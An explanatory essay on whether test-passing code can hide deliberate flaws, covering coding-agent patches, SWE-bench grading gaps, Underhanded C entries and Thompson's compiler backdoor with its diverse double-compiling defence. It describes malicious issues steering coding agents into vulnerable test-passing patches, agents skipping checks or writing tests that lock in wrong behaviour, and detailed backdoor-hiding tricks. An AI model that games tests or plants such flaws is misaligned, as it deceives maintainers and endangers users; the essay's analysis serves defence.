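# Can test-passing code hide deliberate malice? Underhanded C, Thompson's compiler attack and patches written by coding agents

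## What does passing the tests show about code?

Software can pass every test its developers run and still contain a deliberate flaw. In 1984 Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, described a compiler (the program that turns source code into something a machine can run) that secretly adds a backdoor to other programs as it builds them. The Underhanded C Contest later invited programmers to write harmful code that looks innocent to a reader. Language models now write a growing share of the changes that software projects accept, often working from bug reports filed by strangers, and the projects rely on automatic tests to sort good changes from bad. How much they should trust a passing test depends on what tests can measure and on who had a hand in the change before the tests ran.

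### From a bug report to a merged patch

Microsoft's *Ten Months with Copilot Coding Agent in dotnet/runtime* (2026) describes a routine case from the core code of .NET, the company's platform for building and running programs. A developer on the team noticed a bug in the code that decodes Base64, a way of writing binary data as plain text. When the input contained blank characters and the space reserved for the output was small, the code wrongly reported that the output would not fit. The developer filed an issue (a bug report or request in the project's tracker) with steps to reproduce the error and a note on the likely cause.

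A few minutes later a maintainer, someone with the right to accept changes, assigned the issue to GitHub's Copilot. Copilot was working as a coding agent, which is a language model that uses tools to read an issue and the source code, edit the code, run tests and submit a patch. A patch is a proposed set of changes to a program's source code, and GitHub, the site that hosts the project, calls a submitted patch a pull request. The agent added one missing condition and a few tests. Reviewers wanted more tests, the agent wrote them, and the team merged the patch into the program. The developer who had filed the issue later realised that the bug had other variants, and opened a second pull request to deal with them. The agent's fix was correct and stayed as it was, but it covered only the case in the issue, and no test had caught the other variants.

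Several people influenced this patch. An insider filed the issue in this case, but almost anyone can file one on a public project. Between May 2025 and March 2026, the agent submitted 878 patches to this codebase, of which 464 link to an issue. In 180 of those cases, the issue reached the agent on the day it was filed. Outside contributors wrote 31% of these issues. Their median wait before reaching the agent was 2.7 hours, and the shortest was under two minutes.

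Only a maintainer can start the agent in this project. Maintainers also control the existing source code, the standing instructions that the agent reads, the test suite (the automatic checks that the project runs on its code), and continuous integration (CI), which builds and tests each proposed change. Their control over the tests is only partial, because the agent writes new tests along with its fix and can pass those tests without having understood the problem. Test code made up 65.7% of the lines added in its merged patches. Microsoft warns that some such tests record existing wrong behaviour as the expected result, so that a later, correct fix will look like a fault.

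Human reviewers approve the agent's patches before they are merged into the .NET core code, and the merged patches drew a median of ten comments. Microsoft's *How the .NET MAUI Team uses GitHub Copilot for Productivity* (2025) describes a shorter process that the neighbouring MAUI team called a "dream scenario": someone files an issue, a team member assigns it to Copilot with a few tips, CI runs, the tests pass, and the patch goes in. The team was still far from this, having merged only 16.7% of the 54 patches the agent had recently submitted to its main codebase. But *When Correct Patches Become Vulnerable* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2025) points out that many projects already let CI merge a change automatically once the tests pass, which makes the tests the final check.

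In *Adversarial Testing of Automated Program Repair Agents for Security Vulnerabilities*, Trad, Chen and colleagues (2026) assume an attacker who can only write the issue, as any member of the public can. The attacker has no control over the source code, the tests, the CI pipeline or the agent's internals. Trad and colleagues still got the intended flaw into a test-passing patch in about half of all attempts.

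Such an attacker wants a vulnerability, which is a flaw that an attacker can use, whether accidental or deliberate. A backdoor is a deliberate vulnerability. Hidden behaviour often has a trigger, which is the input, date or other circumstance under which it runs, and a test that never supplies the trigger will pass. For example, some entries in underhanded code contests misbehave on only one date.

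### How SWE-bench decides that a patch is correct

Much of what researchers know about coding agents comes from a single marking scheme. In *SWE-bench*, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built a set of 2,294 repair tasks from the history of 12 popular Python projects. They started with about 90,000 pull requests and kept merged ones that resolved an issue and changed the project's test files. They ran the tests before and after each human fix and discarded any task where no test went from failing to passing.

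Those two runs determine which tests are used to judge a patch. Tests that failed before the human fix and passed after it check whether the patch fixes the issue. Tests that passed both before and after check whether it broke anything that used to work. The agent receives the issue and the code from before the fix, but does not see the tests. To grade the patch, a script restores the old code, adds the tests from the human fix, applies the agent's patch and runs the tests. The patch counts as correct only if every test of both kinds passes, and a test missing from the results counts as a failure. The median task has one test of the first kind and 51 of the second, so typically only one test checks whether the reported problem is fixed.

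*Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution*, a survey from November 2026, still describes success in these terms, although scores have risen sharply. The best model in 2023 resolved 1.96% of the tasks. By February 2026, the top score on SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks checked by human experts, was 80.9%, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

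SWE-bench's marking script runs only the test files that the original fix changed. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) ran the projects' full test suites on passing patches from three tools and found that 7.8% of the patches failed. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) wrote stronger tests, which rejected 2,184 of 11,041 passing patches (19.78%) from thirty leading agents.

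Human reviewers are stricter still. For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), the research group METR had four maintainers from three of the projects review 296 AI-written patches without telling them where the patches came from. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of those that passed the tests. That figure is adjusted for their own inconsistency; they accepted only 68% of the human-written patches that the projects had merged. Some rejections concerned style, but in other cases the maintainers judged that the patch did not fix the bug or broke something else. The agents had no chance to revise after feedback, as a person would, and the newest model tested, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is well behind the models of late 2026.

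The tests can also reject correct patches. OpenAI audited 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that one of its models often failed and found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4%, many of which caused such rejections. It also found that leading models had seen some of the solutions in training, and it stopped reporting scores on the benchmark. It recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, but withdrew that recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimated that about 30% of the Pro tasks were broken too, some because their tests checked so little that incomplete fixes could pass.

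### Why tests cannot show that a flaw is absent

Better tests would shrink these error rates but not remove the underlying difficulty. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra remarked that testing is a very effective way to show the presence of bugs but "never to show their absence". His lecture *On the reliability of programs* gives the example of a machine at his university that multiplied 27-bit numbers. It could perform 2^54 different multiplications, and at 2^14 per second, trying them all would take 2^40 seconds, or some 30,000 years. Any feasible set of tests is therefore a tiny sample and can miss whole classes of critical cases.

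Dijkstra's remark is too strong if taken literally, and he knew it. The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out that he allowed elsewhere that one can prove a function correct by trying every input, if the set of inputs is finite. But the number of inputs quickly becomes too large to try them all.

Suppose a function takes one 32-bit number and goes wrong for exactly one value. There are 2^32, or 4,294,967,296, possible values. A single random test misses the bad one with probability 1 − 1/2^32, and a million independent tests all miss it with that probability raised to the millionth power. The chance of at least one hit is therefore

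1 − (1 − 1/2^32)^1,000,000 ≈ 1,000,000 / 4,294,967,296 ≈ 0.00023,

or about 1 in 4,300. An even chance of a hit would take some three billion tests. With only one such input the tester can stop sampling and try everything, which at a million tests per second takes about 72 minutes. Add a second 32-bit input and the same job takes more than half a million years.

Developers usually test ordinary cases, extreme values and inputs that have caused trouble before. This is a sensible way to look for honest mistakes, but it offers less protection when someone else has chosen the input that triggers the fault.

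Dijkstra's answer was to reason from the program's internal structure instead of treating it as a black box. Measuring test coverage is an easy step in that direction. A coverage tool records which lines of a program run during the tests and reports the lines that never ran. Suppose the fault in the example has its own branch, a few lines that run only when the input equals the one bad value. The million tests have only a 1 in 4,300 chance of running those lines, so the report will almost certainly list them. Anyone who reads the report can then find the bad value in the source code, in the comparison next to those lines.

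Someone has to read the lines that tests don't run, but an unrun line is only a reason to look, because ordinary programs contain plenty of code that tests seldom reach, such as code for rare errors. Coverage is also little help in judging the lines that did run. Yu and colleagues separate "coverage gaps", where tests never reach the changed code, from "semantic blind spots", where tests run the code but do not check enough of what it does. Their example of a blind spot comes from Django, a toolkit for building websites. A correct patch had to convert a database password to text before handing it to another program. Agents wrote 25 patches that left out this conversion, and all of them passed because the only password in the test was already text. The tests ran the faulty line, but never with a number as the password, and a coverage report can't list a missing conversion.

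### Correct, secure, intended

The measurements so far concern whether code does its job, not whether it is secure. Developers wrote the tests in SWE-bench to confirm particular fixes, whereas security depends on what a program does with inputs that nobody on the project thought to try. The human review was not set up to look for security problems either. The form that METR gave its maintainers offered three reasons for rejecting a patch (it fails to resolve the issue or has bugs, it breaks other code, or its quality is poor), and none was specific to security. A patch can therefore fix the reported bug, pass the tests and still add a vulnerability. Such a patch is usually called "functionally correct yet vulnerable".

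The code may not show whether anyone intended a flaw. Wang and colleagues describe a coding agent's patch to SymPy, a program for symbolic mathematics that wrongly reported imaginary coordinates when a certain option was off. The agent made the program skip the check whenever the option was off. The tests passed, but the program would now accept points that actually had imaginary coordinates. There is no reason to suspect anything worse than a shortcut. But if the check had controlled access to an account, skipping it would have created a vulnerability, and the same lines written by someone who wanted that access would have been a backdoor.

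Coding agents make it harder to tell who intended a flaw, because whoever wants it may not be the one who writes it. In the attack that Chen et al. and Trad et al. consider, the person who filed the issue is malicious, while the agent tries to follow instructions and the maintainers see a fix that works. In principle, the malicious party could also be the agent or someone who tampered with its model. The test results might be the same in each case, so evidence of intent has to come from who filed the issue, what it asked for, and what the agent did while producing the patch.

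## What did the Underhanded C Contest demonstrate?

Entrants in an underhanded code contest deliberately write harmful programs that look innocent, and they usually explain the trick to the judges. Two decades of these contests have produced a public collection of flaws known to be deliberate. In many cases, the rules also required the program to work correctly whenever someone tested it.

### From miscounted votes to fake warheads

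Daniel Horn ran the earliest contest of this kind, the Obfuscated V contest, around the US presidential election of 2004. Horn (2004), in *Obfuscated Vote Counting Contest*, cited two inspirations: scandals over electronic voting, and an existing contest for baffling programs in C, a widely used programming language that does little to protect programmers from their own mistakes. Horn wanted programs that were easy to read but counted votes incorrectly. Each had to take in a string of letters (K for Kerry, B for Bush, N for Nader) and print totals that favoured one candidate, while appearing to count properly.

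Entrants could make their programs miscount votes every day or only on 2 November, Election Day. Under the rules in Horn's *The Obfuscated V contest* (2004), the organisers would run the date-dependent programs on 1 November and expect a correct tally. On 2 November, judges would read the code, pick the program that looked most correct, and run it, and that program would win if it miscounted.

Paul Parkanzky won the date-dependent category. His program wrote the day of the month as a word into a space big enough for "first" or "third" but not for "second", which is one letter longer. On 2 November the word overflowed into neighbouring memory and shifted votes to Bush. Michal Zalewski won the other category with a program that gave Bush a tenth of the votes on any date.

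Scott Craver of Binghamton University also entered, using a variable named with a lowercase L, which looks like the digit 1. The variable's value became 104 on Election Day. He then founded the Underhanded C Contest, which ran from 2005 to 2009 and from 2013 to 2015 with a new task each time. Entrants wrote an encryption program that was occasionally weak (2007), a tool that failed to black out parts of an image properly (2008), airline software that lost luggage on request (2009), surveillance code that tipped off the people under surveillance (2014), and a warhead detector that a cheating country could fool (2015).

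### An error that passes for a beginner's mistake

Entrants to the Underhanded C Contest had to write code that was "as readable, clear, innocent and straightforward as possible" but did one specific harmful thing. Short programs scored higher because they have fewer places to hide a flaw. The code also had to look innocent under syntax colouring, which programming editors use to show comments, numbers and commands in different colours. That rule works against crude tricks such as hiding a live instruction in what seems to be a comment. A trick that relied on misreading, such as mistaking a letter for a digit, earned as many points as a deep technical one.

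Entries also scored higher if the author could explain the flaw away. The Underhanded C Contest's *The 2009 challenge* called for bad behaviour that was "plausibly deniable as a newbie coding mistake". The task that year was to write luggage-routing software that would misroute a bag if a check-in clerk typed the right remark into a comment field. Sam Blackburn's winning program had a filter that replaced swear words with versions containing asterisks. The list of replacements was missing a comma, and C joins neighbouring pieces of text that have no comma between them. The replacement for "damn" was therefore nine characters long, which could push the comment past the end of the space reserved for it and mark the bag's record for deletion. The programmer could explain the missing comma as a typing error, and the clerk could claim to have only been swearing.

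A deliberate flaw is sometimes identical to a common mistake. In the 2007 encryption task, David Wagner and Philippe Biondi each submitted the same misuse of a popular shortcut for swapping two values. The Underhanded C Contest's *This year's challenge* (2007) describes the misuse as a common bug, so whoever wrote it could plausibly call it an accident.

The rules also made the flaws hard to find by testing. The 2007 program had to encrypt between 0.01% and 1% of files weakly, but even those files had to decrypt properly. The obvious test of encrypting a file, decrypting it and comparing the result with the original would therefore pass every time. Emmanuel Colbus won with a program that wrote the secret key into the encrypted file in about one run in 256. In 2015 the detector had to give correct answers for arbitrary measurements and go wrong only under special conditions.

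### Two winning programs

For the 2008 redaction task, entrants had to write a program that blocks out rectangles in an image but leaves some of the hidden content recoverable. The task drew over 100 entries. According to *This year's challenge* (2008), many of them either scrambled the pixels reversibly or appended the original data to the file. Scrambling looks odd to a reader because the natural way to black out a pixel is to set it to zero, and someone may notice the appended data.

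John Meacham's 55-line winner did set the pixels to zero. It used an image format that stores each colour value as decimal text, from 0 for black up to, typically, 255 for full brightness. The program replaced every digit inside the rectangle with a zero, so 7 became 0, 42 became 00 and 255 became 000. Image viewers treat all three as zero and show solid black, but the file still records how many digits each value had. In a scan of a printed page, the paper is bright and the ink is dark, so the pattern of long and short strings of zeros is enough to make the hidden words legible.

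This flaw has no trigger, so the program leaks on every run. A test that opens the finished image and checks that the rectangle is black will still pass, but a test that compares the file's text with the expected text would fail. The flaw is a good example of what Yu and colleagues call a semantic blind spot.

The 2015 task came from arms control. Two countries have agreed to destroy warheads, and inspectors need to confirm that each one is real. A gamma-ray scan would confirm this, but it would also reveal secrets about the design. So a program compares the scan with a reference and outputs only yes or no. Entrants had to write the comparison so that the country presenting the warheads could get a yes for a fake.

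Linus Åkesson's winning entry is 66 lines long and spread over more than one file. Åkesson explains in *2015 spoilers* that the trick depends on the name of a number type. One file uses a shared settings file that defines this name as an eight-byte number. The file that does the final comparison leaves out the shared settings, but it still compiles because C's standard library defines the same name, usually as a four-byte number. One part of the program therefore passes a list of eight-byte numbers to another part, which reads them as four-byte numbers.

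The comparison therefore reads the right quantity of numbers, but at half their size in memory, so it stops halfway through the list and never reaches the right half of the scan. It also splits each number it does read into two. The scan consists of whole-number counts that Åkesson assumes to be below a million, and for such numbers the second piece is always zero, so it matches between any two scans. The first piece is roughly the eighth root of the original, so a value 100 times larger than another becomes less than twice as large. The program still detects where the peaks are in the left half of the scan, but their height hardly affects the result.

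A cheating country could then present an object containing a fraction of the real material, plus another radioactive substance whose peaks fall in the right half. The added substance gets the object past a separate check on total radiation. Åkesson tried this on 1,000 simulated materials, with each forgery made of 10% real material and 90% another substance. A large share of the forgeries failed, but a country that can prepare its fakes in advance needs only one mixture that works.

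Craver (2016) gave several reasons for the choice in *Results of the 2015 Underhanded C Contest*. The cheat needs no access to the inspectors' computer, whereas some rival entries required someone to tamper with its clock or files. The method of comparison is standard, and a reader who misses the mismatch in number types will find nothing else suspicious. About a third of the 40-odd entries relied instead on a special value that C produces for undefined calculations such as zero divided by zero. Craver passed over most of these, partly because experienced C programmers look closely at any division without a check for zero.

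Tests could have caught Åkesson's flaw, because his program wrongly matches two scans that differ only in their right halves. But a tester would need a reason to try such a pair, and the program would mostly give the right answer on random mismatched scans. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, which sponsored the contest, pointed out in *“Underhanded C” Contest Highlights Challenges For Nuclear Arms Control Verification Technologies* that no standards existed for writing or reviewing code of this kind.

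### Five countermeasures against forty programs

In *Initial Analysis of Underhanded Source Code* (2020), David Wheeler examined the entries to Horn's vote-counting contest one by one, and was more hopeful about defence afterwards than the winners might suggest. Wheeler, an entrant in 2004, did the study for the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit that advises the US government.

The flaws were hard to find even with Horn's published one-line explanation of each program. Wheeler found four of these explanations wrong, misleading or inconsistent with the published code. One of those four programs contained no attack, and excluding it left a set of 40.

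About 25 of the 40 entries used old tricks that relied on one of five problems: reading or writing outside the proper memory, misuse of macros (text replacements that C makes before it compiles a program), look-alike letters and digits, code hidden in comments, and confusion between the C symbols for "set equal to" and "is equal to". A 2003 attempt to plant a backdoor in Linux had used the last of these. Wheeler then chose five simple countermeasures and worked out which entries each would catch.

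| Countermeasure | What it involves | Entries caught, of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Compiler warnings | Switching on the compiler's optional warnings about doubtful code | 15 |
| Limits on macros | Allowing macros only where C offers no other way | 9 |
| No look-alike names | Forbidding names that a reader could mistake for the digits 1 and 0 | 8 |
| Memory checker | Running the program under a tool that reports access outside the proper memory | 5 |
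| Visible comments | Using syntax colouring and reformatting the code so that nothing can hide in a comment | 2 |

Nine entries were caught by two countermeasures each, so the total caught is 30, or 75%. Another entry should have triggered a compiler warning about misleading indentation, but a compiler bug prevented it. Wheeler judged that six of the remaining nine would look suspicious to a human reviewer, for instance because they repeated large blocks of code for no good reason. The other three, or 7.5% of all entries, were neither detectable by the five countermeasures nor suspicious. One prepared only part of a list before using it, one read numbers as the wrong type (similar to Åkesson's trick), and one checked twice for a lowercase "n" instead of checking for "n" and "N". Wheeler thought that new compiler warnings could catch the last two and that more advanced checks might catch the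 first.

These results fit the contest's requirement that flaws be deniable. A flaw that looks like an honest mistake has to resemble the mistakes honest programmers make, and programmers have spent decades building tools to find those. Fooling a tool is also a different skill from fooling a person. The judges' favorite programs, by Parkanzky and Zalewski, both set off compiler warnings in Wheeler's study. None of the five countermeasures caught the program with the doubled "n", though the judges gave it only 3.7 out of 10.

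Wheeler concedes that someone who has studied the attacks before choosing the countermeasures is bound to do well, but replies that the study aimed only to show that a small set of general measures can often detect underhanded code. That is fair, but it means that the 75% figure is not an estimate of how these measures would do against new attacks. Wheeler ran the compiler on every program but predicted the memory checker's results from how it works. The compiler was also about fifteen years newer than the ones the entrants had written for, whereas an attacker today would write for today's compilers. In the 2007 contest, compiler warnings caught none of the published winning entries. Wheeler had asked for the full set of entries but had not received it when the study came out, so nobody knows how the five measures would have done on this stronger material. Wheeler recommends that defenders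 keep the details of some countermeasures private, partly so that attackers cannot be sure what they have to evade.

Testing was not among the five, though Wheeler lists testing with good coverage among the other defences worth using. In an appendix, Wheeler notes that good tests could expose the 31 of the 40 entries that do not depend on the date, because each of them always gets some votes wrong. The other nine were written to count correctly until Election Day, so a tester could try every kind of ballot on 1 November and find no errors. To catch them, the tester would have to think to vary the date as well as the votes.

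Coverage reports help expose some of these programs. One of Wheeler's entries kept its cheating code in separate lines that ran only on Election Day, and Wheeler says complete coverage would find it trivially. Parkanzky's program is harder to catch this way because the line that does the damage also runs on other days, and only the length of a word changes.

Inspecting the source code does not require guessing the trigger. Wheeler's countermeasures caught seven of the nine date-dependent entries, and the other two looked suspicious. For six of the seven, a compiler warning or a rule about names or macros was enough. These are simple forms of static analysis, which automatically checks code for known dangerous patterns without running it. The seventh depended on the memory checker, which monitors a program as it runs and can detect only problems that occur during that run.

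### What changed in Solidity, and why cryptography was harder

Solidity, a language for writing programs that run on a blockchain and often control money, was young enough to change in response to a contest, which most languages cannot easily do. Nick Johnson organised the first Underhanded Solidity contest in 2017, and the language's lead developer, Christian Reitwiessner, was one of the judges. Many entries gave a variable the same name as one of the language's built-in values, such as the current time, so that a reader would mistake one for the other. Reitwiessner, quoted by Wheeler, said the developers had added warnings about this shortly before the contest and were still extending them afterwards. Another common trick was to send money to one of these programs, called smart contracts, without running the code that keeps its accounts, which Reitwiessner found hard to prevent through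 the language itself. According to Wheeler, the developers used the entries to refine both the language and its compiler, blocking some attacks and adding warnings about others.

Entrants still kept finding new places to hide malicious code. In 2022 the task was to build a currency exchange that looked fair but could be manipulated, and Tynan Richards won with a program whose trick none of the judges could find without the explanation. The exchange's administrator could raise its fees, but a seven-day delay was supposed to give customers time to withdraw their money first. The code that announced a new fee depended on the order of two steps. Solidity normally carries out such steps from left to right, but in this one situation it does so from right to left, as its documentation states. The new fee therefore took effect immediately and had no cap, so the administrator could empty the exchange.

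The judges had found seven lesser weaknesses in the program but missed the one that mattered. *Announcing the Winners of the Underhanded Solidity Contest 2022* (Heintel, 2022) includes one judge's opinion that a good test, or a fuzzer (a tool that feeds a program large numbers of generated inputs), would definitely have found it. The flaw appeared whenever the administrator changed the fee, so a test only had to change the fee and check what happened next. Testing was a stronger defence than reading the code in this case, the opposite of what happened with the date-dependent vote counters.

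The Underhanded Crypto Contest, which ran from 2014 to 2018, was less useful to defenders. *Underhanded Crypto* (ianG, 2014) reproduces its rules, which called for systems that look secure to experts but contain a backdoor or a subtle weakness. Wheeler observes that many of the winners exploited highly technical weaknesses in the cryptography itself. A compiler warning can point out a doubtful line of C, but it cannot show whether a cipher is sound. Wheeler concludes that specialists have to review such code in depth, and that simple countermeasures can at least free them from hunting for less sophisticated tricks.

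A winning entry from 2015, a patch to existing software, illustrates the difficulty. The task was to make GnuPG, a widely used encryption program, leak its user's private key. GnuPG's method for signing messages needs a fresh random number for each signature. If the number is not random enough, an outsider can work out the private key from the signatures, as Hornby explains in *Second Underhanded Crypto Contest*. Joseph Birr-Pixton's patch erased this number from memory, and the stated reason was that the number has to stay secret. Erasing secrets is normally good practice. To see the harm, a reviewer would have to know how this version of GnuPG picks its random numbers and what the signing method requires of them.

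### How often would a reviewer be fooled?

The contests can't be used to measure how often underhanded code gets past review. They publish the best entries, and most of the failures go unpublished; the Underhanded C site presents winners, runners-up and a few others. Even a complete archive would give only the attackers' side. Measuring the rate would require having a number of reviewers read the same programs and counting how many missed the flaw.

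Contest judges know that every program they review is malicious and roughly what harm it is supposed to do, while a maintainer reading a routine patch expects it to have been written in good faith. The contests understate the danger in this respect, because a trick that fails with a forewarned judge might work on a maintainer in a hurry. They overstate it in another, because entrants designed whole programs themselves and often had weeks or months to perfect them, whereas a patch has to fit code that other people wrote and look like a reasonable answer to a particular issue. Reviewers may also improve with practice. Wheeler found the flaws easier to spot as the work went on, though the programs were sorted roughly from hardest to easiest, which may account for some of that.

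Other organisers asked participants to find hidden malicious code. In *Hack-a-Vote* (Bannet, Price and colleagues, 2004), student teams at Rice University hid malicious code in voting software and then searched for it in their classmates' versions. Core Security's *Hiding Backdoors in plain sight, again* (2011) announced a contest that came closer to measuring how well reviewers detect backdoors. Its organisers would mix backdoored programs with clean ones that met the same requirements, and ask players to say which was which. That design can reveal false alarms as well as misses. Players would lose twelve points for calling a backdoored program clean, but only one for the reverse mistake.

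## What does Thompson's compiler attack prove, and what answers it?

The flaws in the underhanded contest entries were in the source code, where a skilled enough reader could find them. In his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson described a flaw that no reader of the source can find, because it exists only in the compiled program (Thompson, 1984).

### Why compilers need other compilers

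Programmers write source code, which people can read. A compiler translates it into machine code, the numbers that a processor runs. The result is called a binary, and most users of open-source software download only the binary, according to *Reproducible Builds and Insights from an Independent Verifier for Arch Linux* (Drexel, Hänggi and Méndez Veiga, 2025).

A compiler is a program, so it must be compiled too. Most compiler developers write their compiler in the language it translates. For example, modern versions of GCC, a free and widely used compiler, are written in C++, one of the languages GCC translates. To build a new version, developers compile its source with the binary of an existing compiler, often an older version of the same one. That binary came from an earlier binary, and so on back to a compiler written in some other language. The first C compiler was written in New B, a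 forerunner of C, according to the notes in an annotated copy of Thompson's lecture.

### Thompson's three stages

As a student, Thompson amused himself by trying to write the shortest program that prints its own source code. Such a program can store the text of its instructions once, as data, and print it twice, once as data and once as instructions. This avoids the endless repetition that would result if the program had to contain its own full text. Thompson pointed out two properties that he would need later. Another program can easily write such a program, which can also carry any amount of extra material and print it along with the rest.

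Thompson then described a harmless oddity of compilers. C programmers write certain invisible characters as a backslash followed by a letter. Suppose a C compiler's developers want to add backslash-v for the vertical tab, whose character code is 11. The neat way to do this is to write a circular rule in the compiler's source: on meeting backslash-v, produce the character backslash-v. The existing compiler rejects that line because backslash-v is not yet part of the language. So the developers write 11 instead, compile the source and install the new binary. They can then change the 11 in the source to backslash-v, and the new binary will accept it.

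From then on, the number 11 appears nowhere in the source, and each new compiler binary gets it from the binary that compiled it. Thompson called this as close to a "learning" program as he had seen. The change involves no malice, but the source no longer fully describes how the compiler behaves.

In the last stage, Thompson hid malicious code in the same way. He altered the C compiler so that it added a backdoor whenever it compiled the Unix login program. The login program then accepted either the user's proper password or a particular password that Thompson knew. Anyone who glanced at the compiler's source would have noticed this change, so he added a second one. When the compiler compiled its own source, the second change put both changes into the new binary, using the self-printing technique to copy itself.

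Thompson compiled the altered compiler source once, installed the binary and restored the original source. After that, compiling the clean compiler source with the installed binary produced another altered compiler, and compiling the clean login source with it produced a login program containing the backdoor.

Thompson took the idea from an Air Force critique of Multics, an early operating system, and asked his audience to help him find the reference. It was *Multics Security Evaluation: Vulnerability Analysis*, written by Paul Karger and Roger Schell in 1974. The Multics compiler for the language PL/I was itself written in PL/I. Karger and Schell observed that a backdoor in this compiler could therefore "maintain itself, even when the compiler is recompiled" (quoted in Wheeler, *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, 2009). They thought it would be much more complex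 than other backdoors but still quite practical to build.

### Thompson's code, and whether he used it

In March 2023 an audience member at a Linux conference jokingly asked Thompson whether he had a backdoor in every copy of GCC and Linux. Thompson said no, and added that nobody had asked him for the code in the years since his lecture. Russ Cox, who works on the programming language Go, then asked him for it. In *Running the “Reflections on Trusting Trust” Compiler* (2023), Cox published the code with a commentary and ran it on a simulated 1970s Unix system.

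The program has 99 lines, plus a 20-line script that prepares it. Its file dates show that Thompson had finished it by June 1975, a year after Karger and Schell's report and eight years before he gave the lecture. The program simply looks for a few distinctive lines of text and adds others, which astonished Cox, who had imagined that it analysed programs deep inside the compiler. In the simulation, Cox installed the altered compiler, rebuilt both the compiler and the login program from clean source, and logged in with the secret password. The altered compiler was 12,918 bytes instead of 10,724, so anyone with a clean copy could have noticed the difference.

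Thompson had tried the attack on colleagues, though he didn't mention this in the lecture. The many accounts Cox compared differ in minor details but agree on the outline. A group at Bell Labs known as PWB copied the altered compiler, and eventually the group's login program had the backdoor too. A mistake in Thompson's code made the compiler grow by a byte each time it compiled itself. The group noticed and tinkered with the compiler until the copying mechanism broke, which left them with a clean compiler.

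Thompson wrote in a 2021 message that he was not sure they ever understood what they had found. *David A. Wheeler’s Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* cites the message to correct an earlier belief that the altered compiler had gone undetected.

No good evidence suggests that Thompson's altered compiler left Bell Labs. A well-known dictionary of hacker slang reports a rumour that it reached the technology company BBN, where someone logged in with the username "kt". Thompson told Cox that this could not have happened. The code supports him, because the secret password works only with an existing account and so could not have created a new user. Wheeler's page also relays a story, based on one person's recollection, of a programmer who spent weeks tracing strange behaviour to a compiler that a former graduate student had altered in the same self-copying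 way, including a login backdoor.

### What the attack proves

Thompson showed by example that a program can contain a backdoor even if its source code is clean, because the binary's behavior also depends on every tool that processed the source. One example cannot show how common such binaries are, or that they are undetectable.

An ordinary test of the login program would reveal the backdoor only if the tester typed the secret password. Compiler developers also use a new compiler to compile its own source, compile the source again with the result, and check that the two binaries are identical. Many projects, including GCC, run this test because it catches many accidental errors. Wheeler explains that a maliciously altered compiler can pass it because it copies its alterations exactly each time. The version that kept growing would have failed, but the corrected version that Cox ran needed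 only one extra round before it reproduced itself exactly.

The attack has a natural weakness because the altered compiler has to recognise the source code of its successors. A large enough rewrite of that code would stop the backdoor from spreading, though it would not reveal that one had existed. Wheeler warns against relying on this, since an attacker can prepare for such changes, and programmers who notice odd behaviour may mistake it for an ordinary compiler bug and work around it.

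Thompson drew a stronger moral: "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." But a programmer who applied this advice by writing every line of the login program would still have received the backdoor from the compiler. Thompson said that he could also have chosen another program that handles programs, or even the instructions built into a processor. To follow his advice fully, a person would have to write all of these and manufacture the chips as well.

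Thompson's moral also goes further than his evidence. The attack shows that reading the source is not enough, but some other check might be. Wheeler argues on his page that everyone relies on strangers for food and shelter, and that trust is a problem only when nobody can independently verify it. Thompson suggested in his lecture's subtitle that it may be more important to trust the people who wrote the software. But their honesty is no safeguard if someone has altered their compiler without their knowledge, as happened to the PWB group.

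For two decades, many people nevertheless thought the attack was unanswerable. Schneier (2006) wrote in *Countering "Trusting Trust"* that "everyone knows that there's no defense", before introducing Wheeler's first paper on a defence.

### Checking one compiler with another

Diverse double-compiling checks whether a compiler's binary matches its source code, using another compiler from a different origin. Henry Spencer, a programmer, briefly suggested the basic idea in 1998, and Wheeler worked it out in detail and named it.

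Let A be the suspect binary, S its published source and T the other compiler. Write c(S, X) for the binary that results when compiler X compiles the source S. In the simplest case, the developers of A say that they made it by having the compiler compile its own source. To check this, a defender first uses T to compile S, and then uses the resulting compiler, B, to compile S again:

B = c(S, T)

C = c(S, B)

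The defender then compares C with A, bit for bit.

B will almost certainly look different from A, because T translates source into machine code in its own way. But if T has translated S correctly, B behaves as S prescribes. Wheeler compares this to giving two compilers a short program that prints the sum of 2 and 2. The two binaries differ, but both print 4. In the same way, B and an honest A are different translations of the same program, so they must produce the same output from the same input. Here the input is S and the output is a compiler. C and an honest A are both produced by compiling S with a compiler that behaves as S prescribes, so they must be identical.

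If A contains Thompson's alterations, it contains machine code that does not come from S. C was made without using A, so the alterations could not have got into it, and A and C do not match.

Many compilers are built with a different compiler, called the parent, which is often just an older version. In that case the defender uses T to compile the parent's source, then uses the result to compile S. Wheeler's first paper, from 2005, covered only compilers that compile themselves, and the dissertation extended the method to the rest.

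The method depends on several assumptions:

- The defender needs good reason to believe that T contains nothing that would interfere with this particular compilation. The same goes for the computer that runs the check and the program that compares the results. T may be slow, buggy or even malicious in other ways, as long as none of this affects the outcome.
- T has to be able to compile the source in question and give it the meaning its authors intended. A Java compiler cannot compile C code, for example.
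- The compiler under test, or its parent, has to be deterministic, which means that it always produces the same output from the same input. T itself need not be.
- The defender needs the right source code and an exact record of how the developers built A. Wheeler recommends repeating the original build first, to see whether it gives A again. In his experience it often does not, because many organisations fail to record everything that affected the build.

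A match is strong evidence because an attacker would have had to corrupt both A and T in a way that produced the same result. Cox points out that the defender doesn't need to know which compiler is more suspicious, because if the binaries match, either both compilers are clean or both carry the same backdoor. The defender also chooses T after the attacker has acted, and can write a simple compiler for the purpose, keep it secret, and repeat the check with as many other compilers as necessary.

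This is also why Wheeler doesn't recommend switching to T for everyday use. Earlier proposals to switch compilers moved the problem from one compiler to another, and a compiler simple enough to check thoroughly may be too slow or limited for normal work. When T is used only as a check, an attacker has to defeat both compilers.

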